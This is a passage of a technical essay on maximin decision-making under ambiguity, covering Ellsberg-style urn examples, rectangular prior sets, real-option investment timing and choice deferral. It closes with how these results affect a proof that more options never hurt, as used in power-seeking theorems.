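An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball. The agent has a ticket that pays 1 if the ball is yellow, and the agent may add either red or black as a second winning color. It treats every mixture of black and yellow as possible.

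Before the draw, the agent prefers to add black rather than red to a bet on yellow. A bet on black or yellow wins with probability 2/3 whatever the mix of those two colors, while a bet on red or yellow has a guaranteed winning probability of only 1/3, because there may be no yellow balls.

Now suppose the agent adds a color only after learning whether the ball is yellow. If it is yellow, the ticket pays anyway. If it isn't, the probability of red ranges from 1/3, if all 60 uncertain balls are black, to 1, if none of them are. Red therefore guarantees at least a 1/3 chance of winning and black guarantees 0, so the agent picks red.

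Viewed from the start, an agent that will pick red has a bet on red or yellow, which guarantees 1/3. If it could not pick red, it would have a guarantee of 2/3. It would therefore pay up to 1/3 beforehand to remove its own option. (An agent that can toss a coin after the news would mix evenly between red and black. That plan guarantees 1/2 from the start, so the most it would pay falls to 1/6.)

The disagreement arises because a bet on yellow hedges a bet on black. If there are few black balls, there must be many yellow ones, so a bet on both is safe. Once the agent knows the ball isn't yellow, the hedge is gone and a bet on black looks risky.

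Other information would do no harm. If the agent learned the mixture instead, it would add whichever of red and black was more common, and would still guarantee 2/3. Learning all the rewards after the fork also did no harm, because the agent then had no uncertainty to be pessimistic about and made the choice it would have wanted earlier.

*Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (Siniscalchi, 2011) adds a safe option to a similar urn example. In the colors used here, the option pays 1/2 if the ball is red or black and 1 if it is yellow. Its guaranteed payoff of 1/2 is less than the 2/3 from committing to black but more than the 1/3 from keeping the choice open. An agent that foresees its own switch to red therefore takes the safe option. Siniscalchi calls this consistent planning, which means that at each point the agent chooses the best plan among those it will actually follow. In the left-right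 example, such an agent takes the branch with no further choices, even though the other branch includes its favorite plan.

If yellow pays nothing, the conflict disappears. Red then guarantees 1/3, the safe alternative guarantees 1/6, and black guarantees 0, and the agent keeps the choice open. The option's value therefore depends on what yellow would have paid, although the agent uses it only when the ball is not yellow.

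The agent may also refuse free information. It would rather add a color before hearing whether the ball was yellow than after. Some critics find this absurd. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that the information does have value, but the agent has to give up commitment to get it. That seems right, and it means that "more information" and "more options" are not separate advantages for this agent.

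### Rectangularity over time

Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, give the condition that rules out such conflicts. Split each probability distribution in the agent's set into two parts, the probabilities of the next piece of news and the conditional probabilities after each piece of news. The set is rectangular if combining these parts from different members always gives another member. When the news is either F or F′, this means that for any m, p and p′ in the set, the distribution

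m(F) × p(· | F) + m(F′) × p′(· | F′)

is also in the set. Rectangular reward sets apply the same idea to separate states instead of successive pieces of news.

Epstein and Schneider prove that an agent that uses maximin at every point is dynamically consistent exactly when its set of priors is rectangular and it updates each prior by Bayes' rule. Dynamic consistency means that if the agent will find one plan at least as good as another whatever it learns next, it already finds that plan at least as good now. A dynamically consistent agent can find its best plan by working backwards, as in the robust Bellman equation.

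The set for the urn is not rectangular, because the number of black balls determines both the chance of yellow and the chance of red if the ball isn't yellow. The smallest rectangular set that contains it lets the first chance range from 0 to 2/3 and the second range independently from 1/3 to 1. One of the new combinations describes an urn in which every ball is red.

| Bet | Guarantee with the original set | Guarantee with the rectangular set |
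|---|---|---|
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 |

With the enlarged set, the agent prefers red both before and after the news, so it would no longer benefit from removing the option. However, it ignores its knowledge that exactly 60 balls are black or yellow, as Epstein and Schneider acknowledge. In their version, the share of black balls is between 1/6 and 1/2. Making the set rectangular lowers the minimum probability of black or yellow from 2/3 to 4/9, below the minimum of 1/2 for red or yellow.

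They interpret the enlarged set as reflecting both what the agent believes possible and its reasoning backwards from its later choices. They consider the condition natural when beliefs are about the next step, as for a random walk whose chance of moving up is always within a certain range. The order in which the agent learns things also matters. If it first learned whether the ball was red, the original set would already be rectangular, and there would be no conflict.

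### Keeping to the plan

In *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) preserve both the original set and the original plan by changing how the agent updates. After the news, the agent applies Bayes' rule to only some members of the set, selected based on its earlier choice and the alternatives it had. In the urn example, an agent that planned to add black keeps only the mixtures with at least as many black balls as red ones. Black then guarantees 1/2 and red guarantees 1/3, so the agent carries out its plan.

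If yellow pays nothing, the agent plans to add red, and it keeps the opposite mixtures. Two agents with the same information and the same remaining options may therefore choose differently because they reached that point in different ways. This agent never needs to pay to remove an option, but the value it assigns to a state also depends on how it got there, so a measure such as worst-case power, which assigns each state a single number, cannot describe the agent.

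According to Siniscalchi, only two of three properties can hold together: complete freedom in how an agent responds to ambiguity (unknown probabilities), consequentialism (choices depend only on what can still happen), and dynamic consistency. Epstein and Schneider restrict how agents respond to ambiguity, Hanany and Klibanoff give up consequentialism, and consistent planning gives up dynamic consistency. Hill (2020) argues that the standard definition of dynamic consistency is mistaken and that a better one removes the conflict.

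People resolve it in different ways. In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (2020), participants made choices about an urn before and after a signal. Most ambiguity-neutral participants satisfied both consequentialism and dynamic consistency, while most ambiguity-averse participants violated at least one.

### Waiting to invest

Economists have studied a simpler case in detail, the real option, which is the right to make an irreversible investment at a time of one's choosing. Waiting keeps more options open, because a firm that waits can still invest later or never, while a firm that invests has used up the option.

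When the firm knows the odds, greater risk makes this option more valuable, because the firm can decline to invest if things go badly. Unknown odds lower the option's value, but the firm won't necessarily invest sooner, because unknown odds may lower the value of investing even more.

In *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty*, Nishimura and Ozaki (2002) consider a firm that owns a patent and must build a factory to use it. In their two-period example, the firm can build now or wait to see whether there is a boom or a slump. Suppose the factory costs 10 and earns 5 in the first period, then 16 in a boom or 2 in a slump, with no discounting.

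| What the firm knows | Value of building now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Boom has probability 0.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Boom has a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Boom has probability 0.5, and the profits are 18 or 0 | 4 | 4 |

In the second row, a maximin firm plans for a boom probability of 0.3. Both values fall, but the value of building now falls further, because the firm would be stuck with the factory in a slump. The firm therefore switches from building to waiting, even though the patent is now worth less. In the third row, greater risk raises the value of waiting and leaves the value of building now unchanged.

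*Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise* (Miao and Wang, 2004) gives an example in which a maximin investor invests earlier than one who knows the probabilities. A project costs 145 and is worth 100 at first, and its value rises or falls by 50% in each of two periods. The investor multiplies payoffs by 0.2 for each period of delay. If the probability of a rise is known to be 1/2, the investor waits for two rises before investing, and the option is initially worth 0.8. If the probability could be either 1/2 or 1/4, a maximin investor invests after the first rise, because investing then gains 5, while waiting guarantees an expected value of only 4. The option is then initially worth 0.25.

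The two examples differ in whether investing ends the ambiguity. In Miao and Wang's it does, because the investor receives the project's current value. In Nishimura and Ozaki's, investing exposes the firm to profits whose odds it does not know. Nishimura and Ozaki draw the same contrast between investing and job search, where accepting a job ends the uncertainty, so a maximin worker accepts sooner.

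Miao and Wang's general model covers both cases. In each period, the agent either stops and collects a final payoff or continues for another period, and it judges both choices by the worst probabilities it considers possible. If stopping ends the ambiguity, a larger set of probabilities always makes the agent stop sooner. If only the final payoff becomes more ambiguous, the agent stops later. When both continuing and the final payoff are ambiguous, either effect can be larger.

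They apply this to a firm considering leaving an industry. If the firm knows what it would get by leaving, ambiguity about its future profits makes it leave sooner. If what it would get by leaving becomes more ambiguous, it stays longer. Similarly, in the earlier comparison of intervals, a maximin agent favored shutdown if the reward for being switched off was the only one it knew exactly.

### How long the ambiguity lasts

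*The Worst Case for Real Options* (Trojanowska and Kort, 2010) studies a firm deciding when to invest in a project that produces profits for a limited time. The firm faces the same ambiguity before and after it invests. Profits grow at an average rate μ, with volatility σ. The firm considers every growth rate from μ − κσ to μ + κσ possible, so a larger κ means more ambiguity, and a maximin firm plans for μ − κσ. The firm invests when profits reach a threshold. Ambiguity lowers this threshold by making waiting less valuable, but also raises it by making the project less valuable.

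Nishimura and Ozaki's main model is the special case in which the profits last forever. In *The Impact of Operational Delay on Irreversible Investment under Knightian Uncertainty*, Delaney (2022) instead considers a single payment that may arrive some time after the firm invests. The table uses their formulas for an investment that costs 100, with a discount rate of 20%, an average growth rate of 10% and a volatility of 20%. The payment columns give the project value at which the firm invests, and the profit columns give the yearly profit at which it invests.

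| Lowest growth rate considered | Payment at once | Payment after 5 years | Profits forever | Profits for 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no ambiguity) | 235 | 142 | 23.5 | 30.2 |
| 5% | 167 | 130 | 25.0 | 27.9 |
| 0% | 137 | 137 | 27.4 | 28.8 |
| −10% | 116 | 191 | 34.7 | 35.1 |
| −20% | 109 | 297 | 43.7 | 43.8 |

Ambiguity always lowers the threshold if the payment comes at once, and always raises it if profits last forever. In the other two columns, a little ambiguity lowers the threshold and a lot raises it. When the payment is delayed, the project's value can still fall after the firm has invested, so investing does not end the ambiguity.

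Trojanowska and Kort also calculate how likely the firm is to invest. Ambiguity can make investment more likely within a short period but makes it less likely in the long run. With the figures above, the firm is certain to invest eventually if the lowest growth rate it considers is at least 2%, and may never invest if that rate is lower. However, these probabilities assume the worst case is true. If growth really averages 10%, profits will eventually reach any threshold, so an outside observer would expect even a very pessimistic firm to invest.

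Miao and Wang find that waiting loses all its option value under complete ignorance. If investing ends the ambiguity, the firm invests as soon as the project's value reaches its cost. Similarly, a maximin agent with a rectangular reward set loses its reason to keep options open.

These models all use sets that are rectangular over time, so the firm never later wants to abandon its earlier plan. The option to wait may become worthless, but its value is never negative, unlike that of the option to switch colors.

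### Deferring a choice

Kopylov (2009), in *Choice deferral and ambiguity aversion*, models an agent that can postpone a choice until it knows more, for example until someone announces the mixture in the urn. The agent has a set of beliefs that it thinks it might hold later. It commits to one option over another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every belief in the set. If it cannot postpone, it gives each option the score

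(1 − ε) × (expected utility under its current belief) + ε × (lowest expected utility over the set).

When ε is 1, this is the maximin rule. In the urn example, the agent would immediately choose a bet on black or yellow over a bet on red, because its chance of winning is 2/3 rather than 1/3, whatever the mixture of black and yellow. It would defer a choice between red and black.

Whether the agent defers here depends on the size of its set of beliefs, because a larger set leaves fewer comparisons that have the same answer under every belief. Pessimism doesn't affect deferral, since an agent with ε = 0, which maximizes expected utility when it has to choose, defers in exactly the same cases. If the set contains every probability distribution, the agent commits only to an option that is at least as good as the alternatives however things turn out. This is like the universal version of the power-seeking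 theorem, with beliefs in place of reward functions.

The rule determines whether the agent would postpone a choice when it loses nothing by waiting, but not how much it would give up to wait. Suppose the agent must bet on red alone or black alone, and could learn the mixture first. The maximin agent would give up none of its chance of winning to learn the mixture, because red already guarantees 1/3, and it would still have only 1/3 if it learned that there were no more black balls than red ones. An agent that considers every possible share of black balls equally likely would give up as much as 1/12, since learning the mixture raises its expected chance of winning from 1/3 to 5/12. So an agent may tend to keep its choices open when it loses nothing by doing so, yet be unwilling to give up anything to keep them open.

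### What happens to the proof by swapping

The second step of the original proof is that enlarging a menu cannot lower its best value. An agent that disagrees with its later self has to value a menu by predicting what it will later pick and judging that pick by its present standard. For such an agent, adding red to a menu that contains only black lowers the menu's value from 2/3 to 1/3.

The claim about most cases can fail as well. Suppose going left commits the agent to adding black to its yellow ticket, while going right lets it add either red or black after it learns whether the ball is yellow. Going right includes every option available on the left. The known share of 1/3 could belong to any of the three colors, which gives three versions of the ambiguity set.

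| Color with the known share | Left | Right, without chance | Right, with chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Black | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

If the agent cannot randomize, left is strictly better in one version and right in none, so the side with more options is better in fewer versions. If the agent can randomize after the news, right is better in two of the three versions. Even then, left is better when red has the known share, so the universal version of the theorem fails even though right offers every option that left does and more. The claim that more options never hurt assumes that the agent will later use them as it now wants to.

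The earlier results still hold for an agent that can commit to a whole plan at the start, or that updates as Hanany and Klibanoff propose. They also hold if the set is rectangular over time, but in that case the swap must respect the order in which the agent receives information. Applying the results one step at a time to any other maximin agent can give the wrong sign.

Even if an agent is consistent over time, counting its options one step ahead can be misleading. In all of the investment models, waiting leaves more possibilities open than investing does, yet ambiguity can favor either choice. The proof for uncertain environments required the choice with more options to contain a copy of what the other choice offers, without giving nature any extra choices. If the firm would receive a single payment as soon as it invests, waiting gives nature another period to lower that payment, so investing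 later is not a proper copy of investing now. If the project produces a stream of profits, nature can lower them whether or not the firm waits, but only a firm that has waited can still decline to invest. A restatement for sequential problems therefore has to compare whole plans, including what nature can still do after the agent's last choice.
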